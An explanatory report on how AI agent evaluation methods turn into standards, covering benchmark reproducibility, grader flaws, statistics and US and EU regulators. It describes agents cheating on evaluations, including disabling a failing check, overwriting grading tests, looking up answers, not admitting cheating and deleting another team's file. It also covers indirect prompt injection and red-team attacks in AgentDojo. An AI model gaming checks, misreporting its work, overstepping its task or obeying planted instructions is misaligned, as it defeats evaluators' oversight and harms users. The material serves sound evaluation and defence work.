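# How AI agent evaluation methods become industry standards or regulation

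## Agent evaluations, and what gives a standard its force

An agent evaluation is a planned test of what an AI agent can do or how it behaves. Researchers in universities, AI companies and government institutes design most of these tests, usually to answer a question of their own, such as whether agents have become better at programming or how often an attacker can trick them. Many of the methods are never used outside the paper that introduced them. Others spread when government agencies recommend them, committees write them into formal standards, buyers put them into contracts or legislators refer to them in laws.

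An AI agent is an AI model joined to software and tools that let it act in pursuit of a goal. The model, typically a large language model, only produces text. The software around it, which engineers call the scaffold, turns some of that text into actions, such as running a search or submitting a form. The scaffold passes the result back to the model, keeps a record of each step, and repeats the process until the agent finishes or runs out of time. The same model can do well in one scaffold and badly in another, so an agent's score measures the model and scaffold together.

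That is a working definition, because the field has not agreed on one. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, which depends on whether the model directs its own steps and tool use. A program that books a flight by following a fixed script arguably meets OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's. The paper treats agency as a matter of degree and grades it along five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, pursuit of goals, and consistency over time. The disagreement matters to anyone drafting a rule, because a standard for "agents" has to cover some systems and leave out others, and a system that only calls a tool needs a different test from one that pursues a goal over several hours.

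### How testing an agent differs from testing a model

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. For example, an evaluator can list four flights, ask a model which one goes from Boston to Denver on 14 March, leaves before noon, and costs under $300, and then compare the reply with an answer key. Many well-known benchmarks work this way, and anyone who has the questions and the key can run them again.

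To test whether an agent can book a flight, an evaluator needs to give it somewhere to act, such as a copy of a booking site, along with a dummy payment card and perhaps an email account for the confirmation. The agent searches, compares flights, fills in the passenger's details, chooses a seat and pays. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) describe evaluation as moving from asking whether an output is correct to asking whether a system behaved correctly over time.

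Small errors add up over many steps. If booking took twelve steps and the agent had an independent 97 percent chance of getting each one right, it would complete the whole task in about 69 percent of attempts. Real agents sometimes notice and repair a mistake, so this figure is a rough guide at best. The environment can also change during or between tests, as when a fare sells out between the search and the payment or the site changes its layout overnight. A test on the live site therefore measures something slightly different each day. Using a mock site makes the test repeatable but less realistic.

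A failed run may also be the evaluator's fault. If an agent is asked to book a flight, and the scoring program checks for a calendar entry that wasn't in the request, the agent will fail however well it books the flight. El Filali and Bedar give a similar example from programming, in which the task description omits a file's location but the grading depends on the agent knowing it.

Results also vary between runs because language models usually generate text with some randomness. An agent that books a trip correctly in 80 percent of runs has about a one in three chance of booking five in a row correctly. El Filali and Bedar argue that intermittent failures may make an agent unacceptable even when its average score is high. That seems right for any task involving a payment card.

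The scoring rule matters as much as the task. Many of the navigation benchmarks that Lassiter and Bent review multiply each success by the shortest route's length divided by the length of the agent's route, capped at one. If the flight booking were scored this way, with steps in place of distance, an agent that took 24 steps where 12 would do would score 0.5. It would score 1 under a rule that counts only correct bookings, so two laboratories could publish different scores for identical behaviour.

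### Process, test and pass mark

People who call for "standardised evaluation" can mean different things. A process standard fixes how to run and report tests. For the travel agent, it might require testers to run every task at least ten times, record the software versions, and publish the spread of results along with the average. Standardising a particular test means fixing the tasks and the scoring, for instance 200 specific bookings on one mock site, scored by one program. A pass mark adds a rule for acting on the results, for instance that a company may sell the agent only if it books correctly in 95 percent of runs and never exceeds the traveller's budget.

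Most existing documents specify only the process, and often loosely. The European Union's AI Act is the clearest case. Under Article 17, providers of high-risk AI systems (those used in hiring, for example) must run a quality management system, which El Filali and Bedar read as an implicit demand for repeatable evaluation. Under Article 55, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but the article names no protocols or tools. In the United States, the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary document from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls for developers to document their test sets, metrics and tools, but does not specify how much testing is enough. The Food and Drug Administration's guidance on AI in regulatory decisions ties the evidence a company must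 supply to the model's intended use, again without fixed performance thresholds. El Filali and Bedar review these regimes only briefly, but the pattern is consistent across three quite different regulators.

They explain the restraint by the pace of change, arguing that evaluation is technical and depends on how each system is built, so a law that named a benchmark would soon be out of date. This flexibility means that two companies can follow the same process faithfully and still publish results that nobody can compare, because each chose its own tasks. It also allows a company to choose an easy test.

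Government bodies get involved in particular tests, though mostly without writing them into law. In July 2026 NIST launched its AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models in selected areas using exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). In October Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. Scale published it through a partnership with NIST's AI testing centre (FedScoop, 2026, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*).

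Pass marks are harder to set because they require more than measurement. A test can show that an agent overspends in 2 percent of runs, but whether that is tolerable depends on who bears the loss and what the agent is for. El Filali and Bedar assign that judgement to risk assessment, which they separate from evaluation. An engineer can measure the rate, but someone with authority to accept the risk for other people usually has to set the threshold.

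### The forms a method can take, and why people follow them

A test method has little force of its own. Instructions that are only a suggestion in a research paper can become a condition of payment when a contract includes them.

A standard usually starts with a research paper, whose method others adopt if they find it useful or want to compare their results with published ones. Shared software makes adoption easier. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), as Lassiter and Bent describe it, gives researchers one program for running agents on nine benchmarks, a public ranking that includes more than accuracy, and automated analysis of the agents' logs, partly to catch agents that exploit shortcuts to raise their scores. Teams that use HAL don't have to build these themselves. Convenience also helps spread protocols, which are published rules for how agents, tools and services exchange messages.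 A product that doesn't support a widely used protocol, such as the Model Context Protocol for connecting models to outside tools and data, may be unable to connect with anything. (The "protocols" in Article 55 are test procedures.) A method or tool that most people use, although no body has required it, is a de facto standard.

A guideline is a set of voluntary recommendations, usually from a government body. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) introduces a draft guideline for measuring how much an AI system adds to what people can do without it. The public can comment on the draft until 22 February 2027. A developer that ignores the final version will break no law but risks its reputation, since customers and journalists can ask why its tests fall short of the government's published advice.

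A consensus standard is a document agreed under the voting rules of a recognised standards body. It is also normally voluntary, and companies adopt it to reassure buyers or to avoid negotiating the same technical points with each of them. In Europe it can acquire legal weight, because companies that follow certain standards are presumed to meet the matching legal requirements.

Buyers can apply more direct pressure by refusing to pay for a system that has not passed a given test, and a large buyer can change a whole industry's practices this way. NIST reports in its news listing that its testing centre has signed an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the US government, to support AI evaluation during procurement for USAi, a federal AI platform. A law has the most force because a regulator or court can penalise those who disobey it, but the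 regulator has little to check if the law requires evaluation without an agreed method.

Methods do not have to pass through these forms in order. HAL came out as a paper, software and a public ranking at about the same time. DualChem went from a company to a government partnership without a vote by a standards committee. With Article 55, the law came first. European legislators required evaluation by standardised protocols while, as El Filali and Bedar point out, evaluation practice was still contested and changing fast.

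### The main bodies

- NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce, develops measurement methods and publishes voluntary guidelines.
- CAISSI, the testing centre inside NIST, evaluates AI systems and works on guidelines with the rest of the agency.
- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the British government's testing body and has worked jointly with the American centre.
- The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links government institutes of this kind and publishes shared practices.
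- The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on AI, in which national standards bodies vote.
- CEN and CENELEC, their European counterparts, write standards that the European Commission requests in support of EU law.
- The Commission's AI Office supervises the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.
- Third-party evaluators, such as the American non-profit METR, test AI systems they neither built nor sell.

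CAISSI is involved at several stages of turning a test into a rule. NIST's web page for the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists its tasks, which include developing guidelines, helping industry write voluntary standards, making voluntary agreements with developers, and leading unclassified evaluations of dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. The centre is also tasked with resisting what the US government considers burdensome foreign regulation. The page lists no power to license products or fine companies.

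### The American centre's names, and "super intelligence"

The centre began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, according to *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. This second renaming probably happened in late September or October 2026, since the name borrows the wording of a presidential order of 29 September and FedScoop was using it by 28 October. The stated mission barely changed. NIST (2025) described CAISI as industry's primary point of contact within government for testing and research on commercial AI systems, and the current page has the same sentence with "SI" in place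 of "AI".

That order, published as The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), is also why American agencies now write "super intelligence (SI)" instead of "AI". President Trump had announced the idea a week earlier, on 22 September (Walker, 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*). At the United Nations, he argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then polled his followers on Truth Social, where "super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" with 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). The order's formal justification is that today's systems do much more than imitate human intelligence, so the older term undersells them.

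Under the order, SI means what federal law already defines as artificial intelligence, which is machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. The term can mislead because AI researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect well beyond human ability, while in federal usage an ordinary chatbot is SI. The phrase "SI-driven uplift" in the title of NIST's draft therefore doesn't imply superhuman ability. Trump also gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress and to consider whether it should replace the one in the statute. A replacement could change which systems fall under any rule that borrows the statutory wording.

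The new vocabulary applies to correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents across the executive branch, but Stanciuc notes that existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt. By 30 September, NIST had already retitled its long-standing topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), although the page still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework". Other departments also mix the terms. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found a State Department page that introduces an initiative as an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then refers to "AI" four times. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered the state's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", so a company there may now meet both terms in rules about the same product.

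## What must be specified before others can repeat an agent test

A second laboratory can repeat an agent test only if the first one reports the tasks, the ability they were meant to measure, the exact instructions the agent received, and the starting state of the environment. The report must also cover the tools and scaffold, how hard the evaluators worked to get a good result, the limits on time and money, the grading program, and the number of runs. If any of this is missing, the second laboratory has to guess, and its result may differ for reasons unrelated to the agent.

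In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) studied 17 widely used agent benchmarks, wrote a checklist for building and reporting them, and applied it to ten. The checklist is based on two conditions. "Task validity" means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested, and "outcome validity" means that the grader reports a success if and only if the agent completed the task. Seven of the ten benchmarks had faults in the tasks, seven had faults in the grading, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. When the researchers found a new fault, they ran experiments to measure its effect.

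### The ability and the task text

The benchmark τ-bench tests an agent as a customer service worker who changes bookings and issues refunds. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket whose fare rules forbid changes. The agent should refuse, and it passes if the booking database is unchanged at the end. Zhu and colleagues tried an agent that does nothing and returns empty replies. It passed 38 percent of the airline tasks, while an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 35 percent. If the designers had written down the ability being tested as "recognises that the fare rules forbid the change and tells the customer", anyone comparing that sentence with the grader would have seen that the grader checks for neither.

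The American testing centre, then called CAISI, met the same problem in security testing. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes a case the centre found when it searched its old test records in late 2025. One of its benchmarks, CVE-Bench, is meant to test whether an agent can use a known software vulnerability to cause some effect on a server, such as making it stop responding. GPT-4o instead flooded a server with random data until it went down. That would have counted as a success in a test of knocking servers offline, but CAISI wanted to know whether the agent could exploit the particular vulnerability, and its instructions had not said so.

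CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* gives the old and new instructions. The new ones tell the agent that causing the effect by any other route counts as a failure. They also relax the old ban on looking up anything further about the vulnerability, which seemed to rule out downloading the program's source code, although human researchers often do that. The old prompt was too loose about the route and too strict about research, and both mistakes can change a score.

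Rewording a task can change how well an agent does, even if the meaning stays the same. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of research and file-handling tasks for general assistants. They used GPT-4o to write five rewordings of every task, then divided each agent's accuracy on the rewordings by its accuracy on the originals. The ratio differed substantially between models, and the newest models were generally only modestly better. Yet most models coped well when the researchers made tools fail at random 20 percent of the time, or changed date formats and field names. On this evidence, a standard that specified the tools but let each laboratory word the tasks would leave open the part that affects results more.

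Publishing the exact text of the tasks helps others repeat a test, but the tasks can end up in the training data of later models, which then score well from memory. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation avoids this by keeping its datasets away from developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. As a result, outsiders cannot rerun the test and have to trust NIST to run it the same way each time.

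### The environment and the tools

An environment needs a defined starting state, which evaluators have to restore before each task. KernelBench, which asks agents to write fast programs for graphics chips, left the correct answers in the chip's memory, where an agent's program could read them. SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, kept its grading tests in a password-protected archive on the same file system that the agent used. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could list and overwrite the archive's contents without the password. The agent could score 100 percent without doing any of the tasks by replacing the tests with one that checks whether 1 equals 1.

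Agent tests that depend on live websites become less reliable as the sites change. OSWorld tests agents on everyday computer tasks, some of them in a web browser. By the time Zhu and colleagues examined it, changes to the sites had broken 13 of its 46 browser tasks. This lowered a leading open-source agent's measured score on the browser tasks by 28 percentage points. Under the checklist, designers should therefore freeze the environment when they release the benchmark.

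Internet access is the tool setting that causes the most trouble in CAISI's records. SWE-bench Verified asks agents to repair old bugs in real open-source software, and the repaired code is already online. CAISI had given agents internet access so that they could install the software they needed, but found that OpenAI's o3 had looked up newer code containing the fix on two of 498 tasks. Other laboratories were running the benchmark offline. CAISI had found no clear preferred setting in the benchmark's documentation, so it learned of the difference only by reading transcripts those laboratories had posted. It now runs coding tests offline, while agents in its security tests may install packages and visit approved sites.

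Smaller details can also affect results. Zhu and colleagues ask designers to state the version of each tool and to halt the test if an outside service fails. On WebArena, a benchmark of web-browsing tasks, the sites limited how quickly an agent could send requests, and some agents failed only because of that limit.

### Scaffold, elicitation and budget

Scaffolds deserve more study than they have had. Rabanser and colleagues used one scaffold for each benchmark. For τ-bench it was a simple program that offered the model a list of tools. For GAIA it was a loop in which the model alternated between reasoning and acting, with a browser and the ability to run code. They warn that other scaffolds could produce qualitatively different reliability profiles. A buyer therefore can't learn from their study how much a model's score would change in the buyer's own software.

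Elicitation is an evaluator's effort to bring out a system's best performance, for instance by improving the prompt, supplying better tools or allowing several attempts. It also covers whether the model's safeguards are on, which readers easily overlook. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes attacks on a simulated company network by models whose cyber safeguards the institute had disabled. According to the abstract, the results do not show how the models perform with those safeguards engaged, as in public deployment. A second laboratory that tested the public versions might see them refuse the task and wrongly conclude that they lacked the skill.

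Evaluators cannot control every setting. Rabanser and colleagues set the "temperature", which controls the randomness of a model's word choices, to zero wherever they could, but kept the provider's defaults for reasoning models, which do not expose that setting. Even at zero, repeated runs can differ because of rounding in parallel arithmetic and the changing load on the provider's servers. Since a standard cannot reasonably require identical outputs from agents that run on those servers, it can instead require a second laboratory's average to fall within a stated range of the first one's.

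Limits on time and money affect some agents more than others, so a score means little unless the cap is reported with it. On GAIA, the amount of text and computing that agents used varied widely between runs of the same task, and Google's Gemini and many of Anthropic's Claude models took noticeably more actions on the hard tasks. A tight cap would cut those models off where extra effort might help, but would not affect a model that gives up early. Suppose a flight-booking agent always succeeds eventually, but spends $2 in half its runs and $4 in the rest. It scores 50 percent with a $3 cap and 100 percent with a $5 cap.

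### The grader

Most agent tests use an automatic grader, and many of the largest errors that Zhu and colleagues found were in the grader. KernelBench checked each program by running it on random numbers, but never varied the shape of the data or its layout in memory. Programs that would have failed on other inputs passed, which inflated the rate of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. WebArena's grader accepted answers that contained the right phrase among irrelevant material, and its AI judge accepted empty replies on some tasks. Those faults inflated scores by 1.4 to 5.2 percent. Earlier research had shown that SWE-bench Verified's tests missed important cases, which made 24 percent of the top 50 positions on its public ranking wrong.

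Graders often fail because they check for a sign of success rather than success itself. In one kind of database attack, the attacker makes the server pause and infers hidden information from the delay. CVE-Bench detected this attack by searching the database log for the command SLEEP, so an agent could pass by writing that command anywhere in a query, even if the server never paused. Zhu and colleagues fixed this flaw and a network shortcut that let agents pass another task too easily. The two fixes reduced the overestimate of agents' performance on CVE-Bench by 33 percentage points.

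Wrong answer keys also distort measurements other than accuracy. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26 for their main results. Accuracy was higher on the clean set, and the agents also seemed to judge their own chances of success better. An agent that solves a task and reports high confidence looks overconfident if a faulty answer key marks its solution wrong.

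### When agents cheat

An agent that can run code or search the web has many ways to satisfy a grader without doing the task. Hamin and Edelman define evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators implemented it, in a way that undermines the measurement. They distinguish two kinds of cheating. In "solution contamination", the agent finds the answer somewhere it should not have looked, for example by looking up a bug's official repair. In "grader gaming", it satisfies the scoring program but ignores the purpose of the task, as when OpenAI's o4-mini disabled a failing check instead of fixing the cause of the failure.

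Successful cheating was rare in most of CAISI's records. It accounted for 0.3 percent of runs on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. On SWE-bench Verified, contamination accounted for 0.1 percent of runs and gaming for 0.2 percent. The figure was 4.8 percent on the internal version of CVE-Bench. These are lower bounds, since reviewers may have missed cases, and they average over models that behaved quite differently. For example, all five SWE-bench Verified solutions that passed the tests without properly fixing the bug came from o4-mini, which gained about one percentage point from them. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess the secret answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, and none guessed right.

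In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on its tests of five newer OpenAI and Anthropic models on security tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) says that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. According to the institute's report, as quoted by CyberScoop, the models often did not mention the cheating in their written reasoning either. Evaluators have to examine what the agent did because its own account is unreliable.

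In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
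|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's interval for Opus 5.5's cheating rate is wide, from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon may not be real. Sampling error is very unlikely to explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table, though. These rates aren't comparable with CAISI's, because CAISI counted runs on ordinary benchmarks that passed because of cheating, while Gray Swan counts every run in which the agent cheated. Gray Swan's definition of cheating also includes overstepping a boundary. In one scenario, an agent told to free up storage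 space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

A test specification should say how evaluators look for cheating and what they do when they find it. CAISI uses several AI models to search transcripts and has people check what the models flag. The searches became more reliable once CAISI gave the models the intended solution. CAISI also suggests grading with extra tests that the agent cannot see, but *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that hidden tests improved detection only slightly on programming problems, while an AI judge was highly effective in clear cases. How evaluators treat detected cheating also changes the score. If an agent passes 60 of 100 runs but cheats in five of those 60, it scores 60 percent when evaluators ignore the cheating, 55 percent when they count the five runs as failures, and about 58 percent when they discard them.

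### How many tasks, and how many runs

Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks. If those tasks are a random sample from some larger class, the standard error of the score, a measure of how far it would typically stray from the true rate by chance, is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.049,

or 4.9 percentage points. The usual 95 percent interval extends about twice that far in each direction, from roughly 50 to 70 percent. Now suppose that a rival scores 66 percent on a separate sample of 100 tasks. The standard error of the difference is about 6.8 points, larger than the six-point gap itself, so the two agents may be equally good. It would take about 500 tasks each for a gap of that size to reach the usual threshold of statistical significance.

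Giving two agents the same tasks can make it easier to tell whether one is better, depending on where their results differ. Suppose the second agent leads by six points on a 100-task test. If it passes every task the first agent passes and six more, the standard error of the difference is about 2.4 points, and the lead looks real. If it passes 16 tasks that the first agent fails and fails 10 that the first agent passes, the standard error is about 5.1 points. Readers can tell these cases apart only if the laboratory publishes the result for each task.

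Repeating each task answers a different question. An agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time, with each run independent of the others, succeeds eight times in a row with probability 0.9⁸, or about 43 percent. Researchers write this measure as pass^k, the chance of succeeding in all of k runs. The similar-looking pass@k is the chance of succeeding at least once, which for this agent and eight runs is almost certain. Someone who can check the results and keep the best one may care about pass@k, but an airline whose agent issues refunds unattended needs pass^k. (An attacker, who can usually try again, benefits from pass@k.)

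Two agents with the same average score can differ on both measures. Another agent might also average 90 percent by always passing 90 of 100 tasks and always failing the other ten. It would pass 90 percent of the tasks eight times in a row, and its owner could learn which ten not to give it. To capture this difference, Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times and scored consistency as the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. With enough runs, the predictable agent would score 1, and an agent that passes each task 90 percent of the time would score 0.64.

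This is one of twelve measures in their study, which they group under consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability and safety. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents often failed to repeat their successes. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a more capable model has more ways to attempt a task. Models became better at stating realistic confidence levels, but on GAIA not noticeably better at identifying which of their answers were wrong. A test that reports one run per task would miss nearly all of this. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a response to NIST's draft guideline AI 800-2 from the same research, draws on results for 14 models and recommends that NIST treat reliability as a main objective of evaluation alongside accuracy.

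### These tasks, or tasks like them

A score of 60 percent on a 100-task test can describe performance on those tasks alone or estimate performance on all tasks of the same kind. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues call the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which NIST published in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3.

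Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can have very different margins of error. Take an agent that always passes the same 60 tasks and always fails the same 40. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 60 percent, because another run would give the same result. Its generalized accuracy still has a standard error of 4.9 points, because a different 100 tasks might have been easier or harder. NIST's *New Report* notes that some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In such a case, a vendor may well advertise that its model is better at this kind of work when it has only been shown to be better on these tasks.

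Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model, a technique that is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In its simplest form, such a model says that the log-odds of a correct answer equal the AI system's ability minus the question's difficulty:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − d.

A system with ability 1 answers a question of difficulty 0 correctly about 73 percent of the time, and a question of difficulty 2 about 27 percent of the time. The statistician treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve, which represents the wider class of questions, and estimates abilities and difficulties together from the results. For 22 language models on three benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning, this method gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simple averages, with narrower margins of error.

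The method also separates variation between questions from variation across repeated attempts at the same question. A group of the models averaged about 83 percent both on word problems about tables of penguins and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. They tended to get a given penguin problem consistently right or consistently wrong, but their results on the same logic problem varied more. The second pattern would be harder to manage in an agent that handles refunds, because nobody could say in advance which cases to send to a person.

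The narrower margins depend on extra assumptions, and all three benchmarks consist of questions and answers. Agent benchmarks tend to have fewer items, which leaves less data for checking those assumptions. It is also harder to treat their items as a sample from a wider class of tasks. For example, two hundred bookings on one mock travel site are hardly a random sample of all the bookings people make, and no statistical model can supply data from the sites the benchmark leaves out.

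### What the report should contain

Eight of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed did not acknowledge weaknesses in their own design. The checklist asks for measures of statistical significance, guidance on interpreting the scores, and comparison with simple baselines. The baseline comparison takes the least work and is perhaps the most useful. Reporting the score of an agent that does nothing would have immediately exposed the problem with τ-bench's impossible tasks.

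Publishing transcripts lets outsiders correct results later. The maintainers of SWE-bench publish the logs behind the scores on their ranking. After users discovered that agents could read future fixes in a project's stored history, these logs made it possible to assess how much the loophole had affected the ranking. When a laboratory can't publish transcripts for commercial or security reasons, CAISI recommends that it at least describe its settings and how it searched for cheating.

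A report also has to identify which version of a measure it uses. Rabanser and colleagues thank four readers for finding a mistake in the consistency formula in an earlier version of their paper, so two laboratories citing the same metric could have used different formulas. They also leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1 percent would still have an excellent average.

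### How strict the settings should be

CAISI wants each benchmark's documentation to say what agents may use and which rules their prompts should contain, so that laboratories no longer choose these themselves. But identical settings don't suit all systems equally, because a prompt written for one company's model may work badly with another's. Suppose agent A scores 60 percent and agent B scores 50 percent with a standard prompt, but A reaches 62 and B reaches 70 after each developer adjusts the prompt. The standard test is repeatable, but it ranks the two agents in the wrong order for customers willing to spend a few hours adjusting the prompt.

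One reply is that needing special wording is itself a defect. Rabanser and colleagues take roughly this view, because customers do not phrase their requests to suit the model. This reasoning works well for an agent that serves the public, but less well for one that engineers will configure once and run for months. Rabanser and colleagues also point out that running every model at the same temperature, zero, may overstate the reliability of a model that is most accurate at a higher temperature, where its behaviour varies more.

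How strictly to fix test conditions depends on which mistake would be worse. Someone testing whether a model could help attack a power grid should worry most about underestimating it, because an attacker will not stick to the standard prompt. That favours strong elicitation, even if the methods differ from model to model. A government buyer comparing customer service agents has more reason to insist on uniform conditions, since a bidder that tuned its own test could win because of the tuning rather than the quality of its agent. Where the budget allows, laboratories could run both versions and publish the score under fixed settings next to the best score they could obtain, with a record of the work that went into the best score.

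## How one security test moved from a university to government use

Unlike a flight-booking test, a security test has to account for an opponent who studies the agent and changes tactics. AgentDojo, released in June 2024 by researchers at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs, is a well-documented example of a security test that a government took up. Within seven months, the American testing centre had repaired and extended it and had found attacks that worked far more often than its original ones.

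AgentDojo measures agent hijacking, which researchers also call indirect prompt injection. An attacker hides instructions in data the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them even though its user never asked it to. Language models are prone to this because they receive the user's request and the outside data as one stretch of text, with no formal way to tell instructions from data.

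### Two tasks and two checks

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Every test case pairs a user task with an injection task, which an attacker plants in the data the agent reads. In the bank, for example, the user might ask the agent to pay a bill saved as a file, while the attacker's planted instructions are to send money to the attacker's account. After the agent has acted using simulated tools, one short program checks whether it paid the bill and a separate one checks whether it sent the attacker any money. The researchers did not use an AI judge because an attack that fooled the agent might fool the judge too.

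They combined every user task with every injection task from the same setting, which gives

(40 × 6) + (21 × 5) + (20 × 7) + (16 × 9) = 629

cases for the workspace, Slack, travel and banking, in that order. This makes the test cheap to extend, since one new injection task in the workspace adds 40 cases. It also makes the test look larger than it is. The 629 cases rest on 97 user tasks and only 27 attacker goals, so they reveal less about other attacks than 629 unrelated cases would.

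The researchers report three scores for each agent. Benign utility is the share of user tasks it completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of cases in which it completes the user's task despite the planted text and without harmful side effects. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which it carries out the attacker's task. An agent that does nothing can't be hijacked, so a low attack success rate is only informative alongside the other two scores. One defence they tested was a detector that stopped the agent whenever it flagged a planted instruction, but it raised so many false alarms that the agent completed significantly fewer ordinary tasks.

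A low attack success rate can also be a sign that the model is incompetent. Among the models of 2024, the more capable ones tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because the weaker ones failed at the attacker's task even when they tried to do it. Success also varied widely between tasks. Against GPT-4o, attacks worked in 92 percent of the Slack cases, but one travel attack never worked. It required the agent to both book an expensive hotel and email out the user's personal information, and GPT-4o often did only one, which counted as a failed attack.

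### Repairs and additions

The American centre, CAISI, published its work on AgentDojo in January 2025, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the current version of that account, says that technical staff spent several days on the software. They fixed bugs in the scenarios and connected AgentDojo to Inspect, the British institute's open-source program for running tests. They also dropped some low-quality tasks, according to the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect*, the American version's entry in the government's data catalogue.

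The staff then added injection tasks for three risks that mattered to the government and that AgentDojo had not covered: running an attacker's program on the user's computer, stealing data in bulk, and sending personalised phishing emails. The first required a new environment that gave the agent a command line. The agent often complied with attacks of all three kinds. These additions probably mattered more than the bug fixes, because a test cannot measure harms that its tasks leave out.

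The centre published its code, and the original project adopted most of the fixes and the new data-theft tasks. *SecOPD* (2026), a study of a way to train models to resist hijacking, counts 949 cases in version 1.2.1 of the test. Since 2024, the workspace setting has grown from 240 cases to 560, while each of the other three settings has as many cases as before. AgentDojo scores from 2024 and 2026 may therefore come from rather different tests.

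### From 11 percent to 81 percent

The centre ran its experiments on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024 and since superseded. It was then one of the best models at resisting AgentDojo's attacks, the strongest of which succeeded 11 percent of the time. Staff from the centre and the UK AI Security Institute then held a red-teaming exercise, in which testers act as attackers. They wrote new attacks for this model while looking at a random selection of the workspace's user tasks, then tested the attacks on user tasks they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time.

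Some tasks are set aside for testing because an attack can exploit a quirk of the tasks used to develop it. The new attacks also worked in the Slack, travel and banking settings, which the red team had not used to develop them, so real attackers may not need to know much about the system they are attacking.

The model did not change between the two measurements, so the 11 percent figure depended on the old attacks at least as much as on the model. Debenedetti and colleagues had anticipated this. They wrote that it is very easy to build a defence that stops any specific attack but not a new one, so testers need to adapt their attacks to the defence they are testing. They designed AgentDojo as a framework to which others could add attacks, rather than as a fixed exam.

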